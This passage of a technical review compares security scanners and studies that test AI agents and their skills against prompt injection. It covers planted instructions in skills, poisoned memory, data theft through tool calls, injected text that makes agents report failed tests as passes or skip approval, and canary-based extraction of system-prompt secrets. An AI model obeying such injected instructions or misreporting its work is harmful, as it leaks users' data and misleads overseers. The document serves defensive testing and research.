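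AgentSeal's probe counts are inconsistent. The headline total is 311, including 143 for injection, but the detailed list has only 277, including 109 for injection. Of those 277, 86 need a paid licence and 191 are free. The breakdown by technique covers only 72 of the 191 free probes. An AgentSeal page for an earlier version lists 72 free probes in total, so the breakdown is probably out of date.

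For the shop, a few tests through each route in the table would be more useful than another hundred rewordings of the same demand in the chat window.

### What a test that reads only replies cannot see

A scanner that reads only an agent's replies misses an email the agent sends without mentioning it. A better judge of those replies cannot catch it, because the reply can be identical whether or not the agent sent the email.

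Each of AgentSeal's injection tests includes an instruction to write a canary. If the canary is missing from the agent's reply, AgentSeal records the attack as blocked, with 85% confidence. An agent that passed the canary to a tool but left it out of its reply would therefore get full marks for that test.

igris, a small scanner for agents, has the same weakness when it connects to a chat address. Its example report lists "Dangerous Tool Execution" as a confirmed finding. Unless the address also returns a record of tool calls, that confirmation depends on the agent's own account of what it did.

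Memory can delay the harm until after a scan has finished. A hostile attachment might cause the support agent to save a note that an outside address belongs to the shop's accounts department. The agent might reply normally that day, then copy the address into an email weeks later when another customer asks about an invoice. To detect this, a chat-only test would have to start a later conversation, ask a question that triggers the note, and get a reply that reveals the effect.

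Excess permissions are even harder to detect, because a permission leaves no trace until someone uses it. If the shop's database account can delete every customer record but no test makes the agent delete one, the agent's replies, tool logs and network traffic will all look normal. To find the excess permission, someone has to read the account's settings or try the forbidden operation directly.

Logs can expose customer data even when the agent does its job correctly. A support agent might answer correctly while its software copies the customer's whole record into a debug log. Employees with no reason to see the record could then read it, and so could an outside company that stores the logs.

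Some Promptfoo tests check more than the agent's reply. Promptfoo's *Coding Agent Plugins* describes judges that can inspect an agent's recorded events and compare digital fingerprints of protected files to detect whether the agent altered them. Promptfoo's *Data Exfiltration Plugin* adds tracking to the hostile web pages described earlier and records whether the agent sends a request to an address planted in the page. If the tracking information is missing, a model judges the reply instead, and Promptfoo warns that missing tracking information is not evidence of security.

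### The OWASP lists as yardsticks

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, lists ten major risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition begins with prompt injection and disclosure of sensitive information. It also includes excessive agency, or giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job needs. Scanner makers often use the list to describe their coverage.

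The list has a single entry for prompt injection, so a tool can be marked as fully covering it after testing only one type. AI Agent Scanner's entry is marked this way, with a note that it tests only direct injection and plans to add indirect injection. A count of fully covered entries would give it the same credit as a tool that tests injection through web pages, emails and tool results.

In December 2025, OWASP published a separate top ten for agentic applications, which covers goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, poisoned memory, and insecure communication between agents. It is a better guide for the support agent because it focuses on what the agent does and remembers. OWASP's *5. AI security testing* lists similar problems that single-turn tests miss, including unauthorised tool calls and attacks that spread from one agent to another.

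The agentic list still does not specify a route for each risk. An attacker could hijack the support agent's goal through a chat message, an attachment or a tool description, but a scanner that tried only chat messages could still count as covering that risk. The shop would need both the OWASP lists for the kinds of harm and a table like the one above for the attack routes.

OWASP risk numbers can also be misread, because OWASP reorders the list between editions. garak tags its agent_breaker probe with risks 1, 7 and 8. In the 2025 edition, 7 is system prompt leakage and 8 is weaknesses in the databases used for document search, neither of which is the probe's main target. In the 2023 edition, 7 and 8 were insecure plugins and excessive agency, which fit the probe much better. A coverage report should therefore name the edition as well as the number.

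### What "open source" includes

garak and Augustus use the Apache 2.0 licence and PyRIT uses the MIT licence. Both licences let anyone use, change and sell the software with few conditions. AI Agent Scanner uses GPL-3.0, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to release its source code as well. Under all three, users can read the attacks and judges in the public code and add whatever is missing.

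Promptfoo's code is also under the MIT licence, but many of its attacks come from a service that users cannot run themselves. Of the 58 plugins in its security category, 43 need Promptfoo's servers, including the tests for indirect injection, poisoned document collections, memory, MCP and data sent out through web pages. Without the servers, the shop could still test for leaks between sessions, exposed personal data and extraction of the system prompt. Promptfoo's column in the table would then look much more like those of the smaller tools.

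Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* states that, by default, Promptfoo's servers receive the application's description, the attack prompts, the agent's replies and the criteria for judging them if the user has no OpenAI key or suitable login. A user with an OpenAI key can send most of this work to their own account, but the server-only plugins still use Promptfoo's service. The command that creates poisoned documents always uploads the complete original documents. Running every plugin on an isolated network requires the paid Enterprise edition.

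0DIN released its scanner under Apache 2.0 in March 2026, and 0DIN's *Open-Source AI Security Scanner* promises no paywalled features. The free version has 179 probes from garak's library. According to daily.dev's *0DIN is open sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*, Mozilla added six from its bug bounty, which pays researchers for reporting flaws. However, 0DIN's *The AI security community needs better tools. Here's ours* refers to a proprietary probe library and offers invited users of the hosted Business tier attacks that 0DIN has not yet made public. There may be a safety reason for holding these back, but users of the free scanner cannot test for them in the meantime.

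AgentSeal restricts both its tests and its code. Its probes for hostile tool descriptions, poisoned document collections and images need a Pro licence. DepScope's *agentseal* gives the code's licence as FSL-1.1-Apache-2.0, a version of the Functional Source License that allows most uses but forbids offering the software as a competing commercial product. Each release changes to the Apache licence after two years. The shop could use the free scanner on its own agent, but a rival company could not build AgentSeal's current probes into its own commercial scanner. Customers who want both sets of tests therefore have to run both tools.

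## Scanners that read skills, tool descriptions and code, tested on planted flaws

Suppose the shop's developers want to give the support agent a refund skill that a stranger has published. They could install it in a test copy of the agent and watch what happens, but a harmful step might run only for certain orders or on certain dates. A static scanner reads the package before anyone installs it. It can examine every file, including parts that a test run would never reach, but its prediction of what an agent would do is based only on the text.

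A skill's main file, SKILL.md, explains the task in ordinary English. The package may also contain scripts, settings and a list of software to install. An MCP server also mixes code and English, because each tool has a description that the model reads when choosing a tool. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, point out that the model treats this description as trusted context. A hostile description can therefore steer the agent even when the tool's code is harmless.

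### Text rules, data tracing and language models

The simplest static scanners compare files with a list of suspicious patterns. A rule might look for a known malicious web address, a command that deletes files, or a stock phrase telling a model to ignore its instructions. Rules run quickly, need little computing power, and give the same result every time, and a developer can see which words triggered a warning. However, they often miss an instruction that an attacker has reworded.

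Data tracing follows information through a program from a sensitive source to an outlet. In the refund skill, the source might be a customer's record and the outlet a web request. The scanner marks the record as sensitive where the script reads it, carries the mark through each variable and function that handles the data, and warns if marked data reaches the web request. This can reveal leaks even when no single line looks suspicious.

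Data tracing misses leaks written as English instructions. SKILL.md might contain an instruction to look up a customer and, several paragraphs later, another to include the result in a report to an outside address. No variable connects the two steps, because the agent carries the data from one to the other.

A language model can read the whole package and compare what the skill does with what it is for. It could recognise that a refund skill has no reason to collect employees' passwords, however the author words the request. The disadvantages are cost, answers that vary between runs, and false alarms. Instructions injected into the files can also manipulate a model-based scanner, which is why Yang and colleagues treat everything their scanner audits as untrusted.

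Three open-source scanners from large companies combine these methods differently. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) describes Cisco's Skill Scanner as combining pattern rules, inspection of source and compiled code, data tracing and an optional language model. NVIDIA's SkillSpector also has fixed checks and an optional model. In both tools, the model looks for particular classes of threat. Because the model is optional, two teams running the same scanner can get very different protection.

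Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, built by Yang and colleagues, uses a language model to audit skills and MCP servers. Its developers write the detection criteria in English, and the model applies them to each package in a series of steps. The tool uses fixed rules where they work better, to recognise more than 75 kinds of AI software on a network and check them against more than 1,400 rules for known vulnerabilities.

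### Flagging a skill and finding the injection

A scanner can flag a hostile skill for the wrong reason. For example, it might report that the refund skill does not list the tools it needs. The developers could then add the list, clear the warning and install the skill with the attack still in it.

In *SKILLSECURER*, Mecca, Verna and colleagues (2026) designed a test to address this problem. They planted injections in skills and recorded the exact text they added, which let them calculate two rates. The generic detection rate is the share of injected skills in which a scanner reports anything. The injection detection rate is the share in which it reports the planted text.

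They used 345 injected skills. Of these, 165 came from Skill-Inject, a collection by other researchers, with 73 obvious attacks and 92 that depend on context. For the other 180, the team took 20 skills and had the model DeepSeek V4 Pro write nine kinds of attack into each, including credential exposure, data theft and prompt hijacking. They told it to fit each attack to the skill's subject. In a skill for testing backups, for example, the planted text told the agent to report failed tests as passes, with no command or web address for a rule to match.

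The team ran Skill Scanner and SkillSpector without a language model, then ran all three companies' scanners with Claude Sonnet 5 and again with DeepSeek V4 Pro. They also tested their own scanner, SkillSecurer, which always uses a model. SkillSecurer prompts the model to analyze the whole package and quote the passage behind each finding, then discards any quotation that does not appear in the files.

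Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged whether each finding from the three companies' scanners concerned the planted text. In the table below, the lower end of a range counts only clear matches, and the upper end also counts plausible ones.

| Scanner | Model | 180 generated: flagged | 180 generated: injection found | 165 Skill-Inject: flagged | 165 Skill-Inject: injection found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
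| Skill Scanner | None | 7.2% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| SkillSpector | None | 40.6% | 25.0–26.1% | 80.0% | 29.7–31.5% |
| Skill Scanner | Sonnet 5 | 95.6% | 93.9% | 100% | 78.8–79.4% |
| SkillSpector | Sonnet 5 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 53.9–93.9% | 95.8% | 47.3–85.5% |
| SkillSecurer | Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Skill Scanner | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.0% | 78.3–80.6% | 91.5% | 81.2–86.7% |
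| SkillSpector | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.0% | 75.0% | 93.9% | 91.5–92.1% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.3% | 51.7–68.9% | 76.4% | 40.6–60.6% |
| SkillSecurer | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.9% | 91.7% | 98.2% | 97.0% |

Without a model, Skill Scanner flagged only one of 165 Skill-Inject skills, because it contained a stock phrase about ignoring previous instructions. SkillSpector flagged 80% of those skills but found the injection in less than a third of them, so most of its alarms were about something else. Counting every alarm as a detection would more than double its apparent detection rate.

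The results were very different with Claude Sonnet 5. SkillSpector missed only three of the 345 injections. Skill Scanner flagged every Skill-Inject skill but missed the planted text in about a fifth of them, because many of its reports were about general issues such as incomplete metadata. It did better on the generated skills, where eight of its 11 misses were scans that failed to finish.

AI-Infra-Guard's ranges are wide because its reports are often too general to match to a passage. When people checked 64 of GPT-5.6 Sol's judgements, they disagreed with 12, ten of them about AI-Infra-Guard. The lower figures may therefore underrate the scanner, although a developer trying to find and remove the hostile text would have the same difficulty with its reports.

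Better detection came with longer reports. With Sonnet 5, Skill Scanner and SkillSpector each produced about four findings per generated skill, although each skill contained one planted attack. SkillSpector often listed the same passage several times under different labels. SkillSecurer produced 198 findings for the 180 skills. The scans cost between about 5 and 17 cents per skill, which an organization that installs a few skills could afford.

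Results also depended heavily on the choice of model. On the generated attacks, SkillSpector's detection rate was 99.4% with Sonnet 5 but 75.0% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. When Mecca and colleagues ran SkillSecurer with the open model GPT-oss 120B, it flagged 98.8% of the Skill-Inject skills but found only 86.1% of the injections. It also reported 214 other problems, most of them unsupported by the files.

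### How far to trust SkillSecurer's perfect score

Mecca and colleagues were testing their own product, SkillSecurer, and several of their choices favoured it. They ran it on 130 skills that a public collection labelled as normal, then drew the 20 skills for their generated attacks from those in which it had found nothing. These skills were therefore clean by SkillSecurer's standard, but the other scanners might still have reported problems in them.

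They also chose Sonnet 5 because it performed best inside SkillSecurer on the 165 Skill-Inject skills, then reused those skills in the final comparison. SkillSecurer's built-in verifier scored its findings, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored the other scanners' findings. However, other researchers had written the Skill-Inject attacks, and the team avoided using Sonnet to both write and detect the generated ones. SkillSecurer's lead over SkillSpector is three injections in 345, too small to show that it is the better scanner.

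The comparison also contained no clean skills, so it could not measure false alarms. A scanner that flagged every skill would have scored 100% on the generic detection rate.

The only evidence about SkillSecurer's false alarms comes from the 130 supposedly normal skills. It flagged 45 of them (34.6%) and made 87 separate findings, of which a majority of three reviewers confirmed 74. The team compares the 15% of findings that were not confirmed with false positive rates of 42.4% for SkillSpector and 84.0% for Skill Scanner, which come from the makers of the collection. But those two rates are shares of normal skills flagged, not shares of findings. The comparable figure for SkillSecurer is 34.6%, which is still lower than SkillSpector's but much closer to it.

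In this comparison, turning on a capable language model improved the results of both Skill Scanner and SkillSpector far more than switching from one scanner to the other did.

### Popular skills and live attacks

Mecca and colleagues next scanned 954 popular skills from skills.sh, a public catalogue. SkillSecurer flagged 168 of them (17.6%) and reported 289 findings. The scanners whose results the catalogue publishes together flagged 378 skills, including 104 of the 168 that SkillSecurer flagged.

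Reviewers checked 100 of the findings and confirmed 84, 68 of them unanimously. They judged the confirmed findings to be weaknesses that a careless author could have left, such as unsafe handling of outside text or excessive permissions. Most of the 16 rejected findings depended on an attacker controlling some input or software, but nothing in the skill showed that one did. The review suggests that most of SkillSecurer's reports deserve attention. It did not measure recall, because nobody examined the 786 skills that SkillSecurer passed.

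To see whether such weaknesses could cause harm, the team attacked five of the flagged skills. They ran each skill with six models in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, inside an isolated test system. They placed the hostile material in things the skill would normally read, such as tickets, web pages and proposed code changes. An attack counted only if it left an effect that the testers could verify independently.

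The attacks worked in 13 of the 30 runs. None of the five worked against Claude Sonnet 5, one worked against each of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, three against DeepSeek V4 Pro, and four against each of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Attacks on one skill never worked, while those on another worked with every model except Sonnet. Since the team picked the five skills to cover different weaknesses, 13 in 30 is not an estimate of how often flagged skills are exploitable.

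With two of the skills, every model wrote that the material looked dangerous, but some still carried out the attack. A refund skill that is safe with the shop's present model could therefore become dangerous when the shop switches to a cheaper model.

SkillSecurer also proposes repairs, and after the team applied them, three of the 30 attacks still worked. In two, the repair added a warning to a troubleshooting section that the agent did not read before acting. In the third, the repair added an instruction to warn the user and wait for agreement, which DeepSeek V4 Flash did not follow. A written warning is weaker protection than removing the dangerous step or the permission it needs.

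*From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026) found a similar gap between a flaw and a working attack. It describes SkillAudit, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for 21 risk patterns and then builds a live test for each finding. Experts planted 186 risks in 29 skills, and the scanner found 90.9% of them, including 97.0% of the severe risks and 81.4% of the minor ones. Of its reports, 77.2% were correct. These figures also come from the tool's own makers.

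On 226 public skills, the live tests confirmed 23% of findings with Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, 37% with OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.1, and 53% with Codex running GPT-5.4. The newer OpenAI model triggered more of the risks, perhaps because it was better at completing what the skills asked for. A finding that one agent did not trigger may still be a real flaw.

### Why the same scanner scores 91% and 6%

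Other researchers have tested Cisco's scanner on collections of malicious and benign skills, with very different results. Truong-Le and colleagues used 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular skills from the ClawHub library. *MALICIOUS SKILLBENCH* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) merged public collections into a set of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills. *SkillSentry* (2026), which introduces a scanner of the same name, also tested Cisco's tool on SkillTrustBench, a collection by Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen.

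| Test of Cisco's Skill Scanner | Settings | Malicious skills flagged | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues | No model, any alert counts | 91% | 55% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, scanner's own verdict | 85% | 67% |
| Guo and colleagues | No model | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-5.4 mini | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | No model, high or critical alerts | 6.4% | 0.8% |
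| Wang and colleagues | No model, medium alerts or above | 12.7% | 2.5% |
| *SkillSentry* | With a model | 97.0% | 53.7% |

Much of the difference comes from what each team counted as an alarm. Truong-Le and colleagues counted a single alert of any severity. In their test, the median was one alert for both malicious and benign skills, so this rule flagged most of the malicious skills and more than half of the benign ones. Wang and colleagues counted only high or critical alerts in their main result. When they included medium alerts, the scanner flagged twice as many malicious skills and three times as many benign ones.

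The teams also gave the scanner different material. Wang and colleagues supplied only each skill's SKILL.md, without its scripts. This let them compare many collections fairly, but the scanner could not detect hostile code in other files. In the same test, SkillSpector run without a model flagged only 3.3% of the malicious skills at its strictest setting and 15.1% at a looser one.

The kind of attack matters just as much. Without a model, Cisco's scanner caught 46.9% of the attacks that Guo and colleagues hid in code, 72.0% of those that combined code with instructions, and only 18.7% of those written purely as instructions. Adding GPT-5.4 mini raised the last figure to 83.1%. AI-Infra-Guard, with the same model, caught 99.2% of the code attacks and 74.8% of the instruction attacks. Both scanners caught only about a third of the instructions that make an agent slip false or biased material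 into its answers.

The mix of malicious skills in a test collection can therefore reverse the ranking of scanners. Guo and colleagues gathered 703 of their malicious skills from the wild and found that two accounts had published 81% of them. Most of these wild skills claimed to need a helper program that was really malware. Google's VirusTotal caught 87.9% of them but only 21.6% of the full collection. A test on the wild skills alone would have made VirusTotal, a malware checker, look like one of the best defences against hostile instructions.

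The backing model is also part of the explanation. Truong-Le and colleagues got worse results with Qwen3 8B, a small model, than with no model. They also changed the alarm rule between the two runs, from any alert to the scanner's verdict of safe or unsafe, so the model may not be responsible for the whole decline. The verdict sometimes conflicted with the scanner's findings. For example, the scanner declared one malicious skill safe despite several medium-severity alerts.

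These differences do not fully explain the results for Cisco's scanner. Without a model, it raised alerts on 55% of the benign skills in the test by Truong-Le and colleagues. In the test by Mecca and colleagues, also without a model and with any finding counted, it reported nothing in 164 of the 165 Skill-Inject skills. Subtle attacks cannot explain the gap, because the scanner raised alerts even on skills that contained no attack. The teams probably used different versions or settings, or counted different kinds of alert. A published rate for this scanner therefore means little without the version, the settings and the rule for what counts as an alert.

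### Blind spots and tests that are too easy

A strong model helps little if the scanner has it look for the wrong problems. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) examined instructions that loosen human oversight, such as those telling an agent to proceed without approval. With GPT-5.4, Cisco's scanner caught 15% of them and SkillSpector caught 46%, compared with 2% and 21% without it. These instructions can be dangerous without containing an attack. For example, the refund skill might have one because its author disliked confirmation messages.

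The scanners also flagged safeguards as risks. In most configurations, 23% to 29% of their alarms were for instructions that tightened oversight, though the share was 13% for Cisco's scanner with the model. A developer who deleted every flagged passage could make the skill less safe.

Planted flaws can be easier to find than real ones if they share a recognisable style. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this effect by training a simple program that looks only at which words a skill contains. The program wrongly flagged 9.4% of benign skills when the test skills came from the same collections as the training skills. On skills from collections not used in training, it flagged 95.6% of the malicious ones but also 62.4% of the benign ones. It had apparently learned how particular collections were written as well as what malicious skills have in common.

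Scanner makers face a similar risk when they test a tool on examples they wrote themselves. SkillFortify, which analyses skills without a language model, scored about 97% on its author's collection, on a measure that combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. In the test by Wang and colleagues, it caught 56.6% of the malicious skills and flagged 45.1% of the benign ones. The drop is large enough to take seriously, although that test withheld the scripts and so may understate what SkillFortify can do.

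The same caution applies to newer tools. *SkillSentry* reports 96.1% recall on SkillTrustBench for its own scanner. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) reports 95.1% recall for a different scanner, with a false positive rate of 7.1%. Both results are much better balanced than those for Cisco's scanner, but independent teams would need to repeat them. Researchers have also evaded skill scanners, so recall measured on fixed test collections may overstate protection against an attacker who prepares for a particular tool.

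### When a false alarm is a real weakness

Many useful skills do things that an attack would also do. The refund skill, for example, has to read a secret key and send it to the payment company to identify the shop. A scanner that looks for code sending keys to outside addresses will flag the skill.

*Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of skills for researchers, gives this as a systematic cause of false alarms. In one scan, 11 of the library's skills received a critical finding, and eight of those skills openly named a setting that looked like a password or key. The library's maintainers ask readers to check each finding against the skill before acting on it.

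However, a benign label usually means that nobody intended harm, and a well-meant skill can still be unsafe. Reviewers confirmed 74 of SkillSecurer's 87 findings in skills that a benchmark had labelled as normal, so some of the false positives in the table above are probably real weaknesses. The shop would want to know about those, but a library deciding whether to ban an author needs evidence of malice.

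The text of a skill is sometimes not enough to determine whether it is malicious. Wang and colleagues found 34 skills that had both malicious and benign labels in their sources. In one case, the same spreadsheet skill appeared in four records, two labelled malicious and two benign. The original researchers had used the skill in several test scenarios, and the labels may have described the scenarios rather than the skill. A scanner that reads only the skill could not classify all four records correctly.

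In a library of 1,000 skills, 20 of them malicious, most alarms would again be false. At the rates that Guo and colleagues measured with GPT-5.4 mini, Cisco's scanner would catch 18 or 19 of the malicious skills and flag about 359 of the other 980. AI-Infra-Guard would catch about 17 and flag about 152. The shop might install five skills a year, so it could manage to read every report. A library that receives hundreds of new skills a day would need a way to reduce the number of reports to read.

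Truong-Le and colleagues built a system in which an agent tries out each skill in an isolated test environment, skips any step that could do harm, and records what it skipped. A language model then judges whether the skill is malicious. When the model read only the skill, it caught 68% of the malicious examples and wrongly flagged 21 of the 60 benign ones. With the records from the test environment, it caught 79% and wrongly flagged five. Adding alerts from text rules raised the detection rate to 85% without further false alarms.

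The improvement requires extra time to run each skill. The team ran each one once, for at most five minutes, so a harmful step that waits for a particular date or customer might not appear. One of the five remaining false alarms was a research skill that installed its maker's software and used its own key. The model classified the skill as malware even though the test run had produced no sign of an attack.

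## How reliably scanners recognise a successful attack

A dynamic scanner can carry out a successful attack and still report the agent as safe because its judge misclassified the result. It can also report a failed attack as successful. Developers who trust the judge then leave real flaws unfixed or spend time on flaws that don't exist.

### The first measurement

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) were the first to compare several scanners' verdicts with human labels, in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*. They ran four scanners (garak, Giskard, PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval, which tests models that write code) against GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B, Command R and Mistral Small. The scanners used about 5,000 hostile prompts, and the team labelled more than 1,000 of the replies by hand.

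All four scanners made mistakes. In garak's worst case, the judge misclassified 37% of successful attacks, but those attacks used prompts that try to draw out biased or offensive text, which have little to do with injection or leakage. For jailbreaks, the category closest to direct prompt injection, the study put garak's margin of error at 11% to 17%, depending on the model.

Giskard wrongly recorded one successful attack as a failure. The model had replied that it was willing to produce unethical content, but a word-matching rule treated "unethical" as a sign of refusal.

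PyRIT's mistake came from a language model acting as judge. The attacker had asked for two answers to the same question, one ordinary and one unrestricted, and the target refused in the first but complied in the second. The judge's explanation mentioned the information in the second answer, but the judge misapplied its instructions by treating any refusal as a failed attack.

Brokman and colleagues rate PyRIT's judges as the most reliable, though some of the supporting figures look misprinted. For example, they report a 0.1% error rate for one model on 20 multi-turn attacks, but a single mistake in 20 would be 5%.

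The scanners tested were late-2024 versions, and their targets were chat models without tools. The 37% figure therefore shows how badly a judge can perform, but it is not an estimate for today's garak or for agents.

garak's developers now measure their own judges. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes tests on replies labelled partly by people and partly by models, and an example results file from January 2026 lists 38 evaluated detectors. The developers grade each detector by its F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of reported successes that are real. Any score above 0.6 counts as at least "good", so a detector with 63% recall and 63% precision would earn that grade while missing 37% of successes. Where these measurements exist, garak includes the detector's errors in the confidence interval around its attack success rate. Where they don't, it assumes that the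 detector is perfect.

### Judges of chat replies

Judges can report very different attack success rates for the same replies. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) gave eight judges 1,040 replies from two Llama models. People counted 48 successful attacks, or 4.6%, while the judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The table shows four of the eight judges.

| Judge | Real successes found, of 48 | False hits | Total reported |
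|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 41 | 27 | 68 |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 33 |
| OpenAI Moderation, a content filter | 13 | 45 | 58 |

OpenAI Moderation reported 58 successful attacks, fairly close to the true total, but 45 of those 58 were wrong. A plausible success rate is therefore weak evidence that a judge is working. A language model that answered a yes-or-no question using written criteria agreed with people more than any other judge did.

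The measured success rate also depends on the threshold for counting an attack as successful. When a model rated the replies from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% counting scores of 3 and above, but 1.3% under the common convention of counting only 5s.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse performance. It compared four specialised judges with more than 6,000 human labels, using a balanced sample on which guessing would be right half the time. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to undisguised harmful requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Averaging several judges' scores did not solve the problem, because the judges often made the same mistakes.

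The two studies conflict less than they seem to. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used only replies that another automated judge had already flagged, which removed most of the plain refusals. In the other study, all eight judges gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 replies, nearly all of which they labelled failed attacks, and disagreed on the other 112. A judge can therefore have high overall accuracy because most cases are easy, yet be unreliable on the ambiguous replies that decide the success rate.

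False hits inflate the measured success rate more when an attacker tries many times and stops at the first reported success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that samples many variations had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after a correction for false hits. garak's hit@k score has the same weakness. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of the replies from an agent that never fails, and its errors are independent, about 23% of prompts will show at least one false hit in five replies.

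### Judges of agent actions

A record of tool calls gives a judge firmer evidence than the wording of a reply, and small checks have mostly found such judges accurate. In *VPI-Bench* (2025), which attacks agents that operate a computer through its screen, two model judges matched human labels on 91% to 97% of 100 runs. *SynChain* (2026) found 96% agreement on 100 runs, and all four errors were false positives. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), human reviewers found two errors in 80 verdicts, both false positives.

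Reliability varies with the type of attack. *TAMAS* (2025), which tests groups of agents working together, checked its judge on 140 hand-labelled logs. The judge's F1 score was 100% for direct and indirect injection, but 75% for attacks in which agents contradict one another.

A larger study found its judge much less accurate. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in files, logs and other material that coding agents read, and had GPT-4o-mini judge 41,824 attacked runs. Three people then labelled 219 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. GPT-4o-mini missed 24 (40%) of the 60 attacks they considered successful and wrongly counted 13 (about 9%) of 151 failed attacks as successful.

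A majority vote among GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did far better, finding 95% of the successes, and 93% of the runs it flagged were real successes. The team had deliberately included 100 runs on which the three judges disagreed, so the sample's error rates do not apply to the whole collection. The comparison still suggests that a scanner using one cheap model can miss many successful injections, even with a full record of the agent's actions. When the team had GPT-4o-mini judge 388 runs again, it reached the same verdict only 90% of the time.

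A narrower question makes the judge's task easier. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, built 90 test cases at Amazon, including one very close to the shop's. In that case, a buyer's evidence in a dispute falsely claims a refund of $1,074.99, while the platform's record shows that only $899.99 is authorised. Ordinary code reads the amount from the agent's tool call and compares it with the correct amount. When the attack affects free text, such as an email, the code extracts that text and a model answers one yes-or-no question about it. These verdicts matched human labels in 97.2% of the judgements checked, which covered both whether the attack worked and whether the agent completed its proper task.

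Other teams also limit how much they rely on a model to judge attacks. *LivePI* (2026) gives the judge the full record and any evidence from automatic checks, and instructs it not to count an attack as successful merely because the planted text appears somewhere. *ASPI* (2026) checks the agent's environment first and uses two models where fixed rules are insufficient. It counts ambiguous cases as failed attacks, which reduces false positives but probably increases the number of missed attacks.

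A judge can also detect a problem that the report omits. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) looked for ordinary defects, rather than attacks, in a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. In 100 test conversations, the automated quality gate reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

The model judge did note suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but its scoring form had no category for errors in the shopping cart or the order confirmation, so it filed 113 of 114 such notes under "brand voice". The gate did not use these scores anyway, and failed a conversation only for a crash, a missing reply or a broken fixed rule. A shop that builds its own scan should therefore plant a known failure and confirm that it appears in the final report.

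### What each kind of proof misses

A scanner can search the agent's reply for specific text, use a model to judge whether the attack succeeded, look for a canary, or check for a side effect such as a sent email. The table shows how these methods apply to the support agent, provided that the judging model can read the tool calls and the canary search covers both replies and delivered emails.

| What the support agent does | Text match on the reply | Model's opinion | Canary search | Check of the mail server |
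|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses, but quotes the attacker's phrase | False hit | Usually correct | Correct | Correct |
| Emails the record to the attacker and replies normally | Miss | Usually correct | Correct | Correct |
| Claims to have sent an email but sends none | False hit | Correct if it compares the claim with the tool calls | Correct | Correct |
| Emails the record in encoded or reworded form | Miss | May recognise it | Miss | Finds the email, but may not recognise the data |
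| Invents a system prompt | False hit | Easily fooled | Correct | No evidence either way |
| Tries to send the record, but a filter blocks it | Miss | Depends on whether attempts count | No leak found, injection missed | No leak found, injection missed |

#### Text matching

Text matching often fails because a refusal can contain the same words as a harmful answer. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a scan that reported many successes, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It estimates that the default text matchers in most such scanners catch about 90% of successful attacks but also flag about 30% of harmless replies from modern models. At those rates, if 5% of attacks succeed, about 86% of such a matcher's hits will be false.

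*Spider-Sense* (2026) adds that a string match cannot reliably distinguish a refusal from a technical failure. If the support agent tries to email a customer's record but mistypes the tool's input, no data leaks. The agent still obeyed the attacker and may succeed next time.

#### A model's opinion

A model used as a judge can recognise a reworded secret, but its verdict depends on how the tester defines success. *Hidden in Memory* instructs its judge to count an attack as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's goal or claimed to have done so. Under that rule, an attack would count as successful even if the agent only claimed to have sent an email.

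Yes-or-no verdicts also hide partial successes. In *AgentArmor* (2025), the judge separates full attacks from those in which the agent completes only some steps or takes every step but gets a detail wrong. In the shop's canary test, a lookup with no email would count as a partial success.

#### A recovered canary

Recovering an exact canary is very strong proof of disclosure. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) put a random 16-character code in the system prompt of 363 models and told each model to protect it. An attacking agent, guided by a researcher, then tried to extract the code. Software between the agent and the model hid the code from the agent, and only an exact match counted. With about 5 × 10²⁸ possible codes, a lucky guess is virtually impossible. The agent recovered the code from 296 models.

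Each recovery proves that the model followed a user's request over its system prompt at least once. A model may treat personal data differently from a meaningless string, so a recovery does not prove that it would reveal a customer's address. The study also used an adaptive attacker and stopped counting after the first recovery from each model, so its 82% is a share of models, not the chance that a single attack works.

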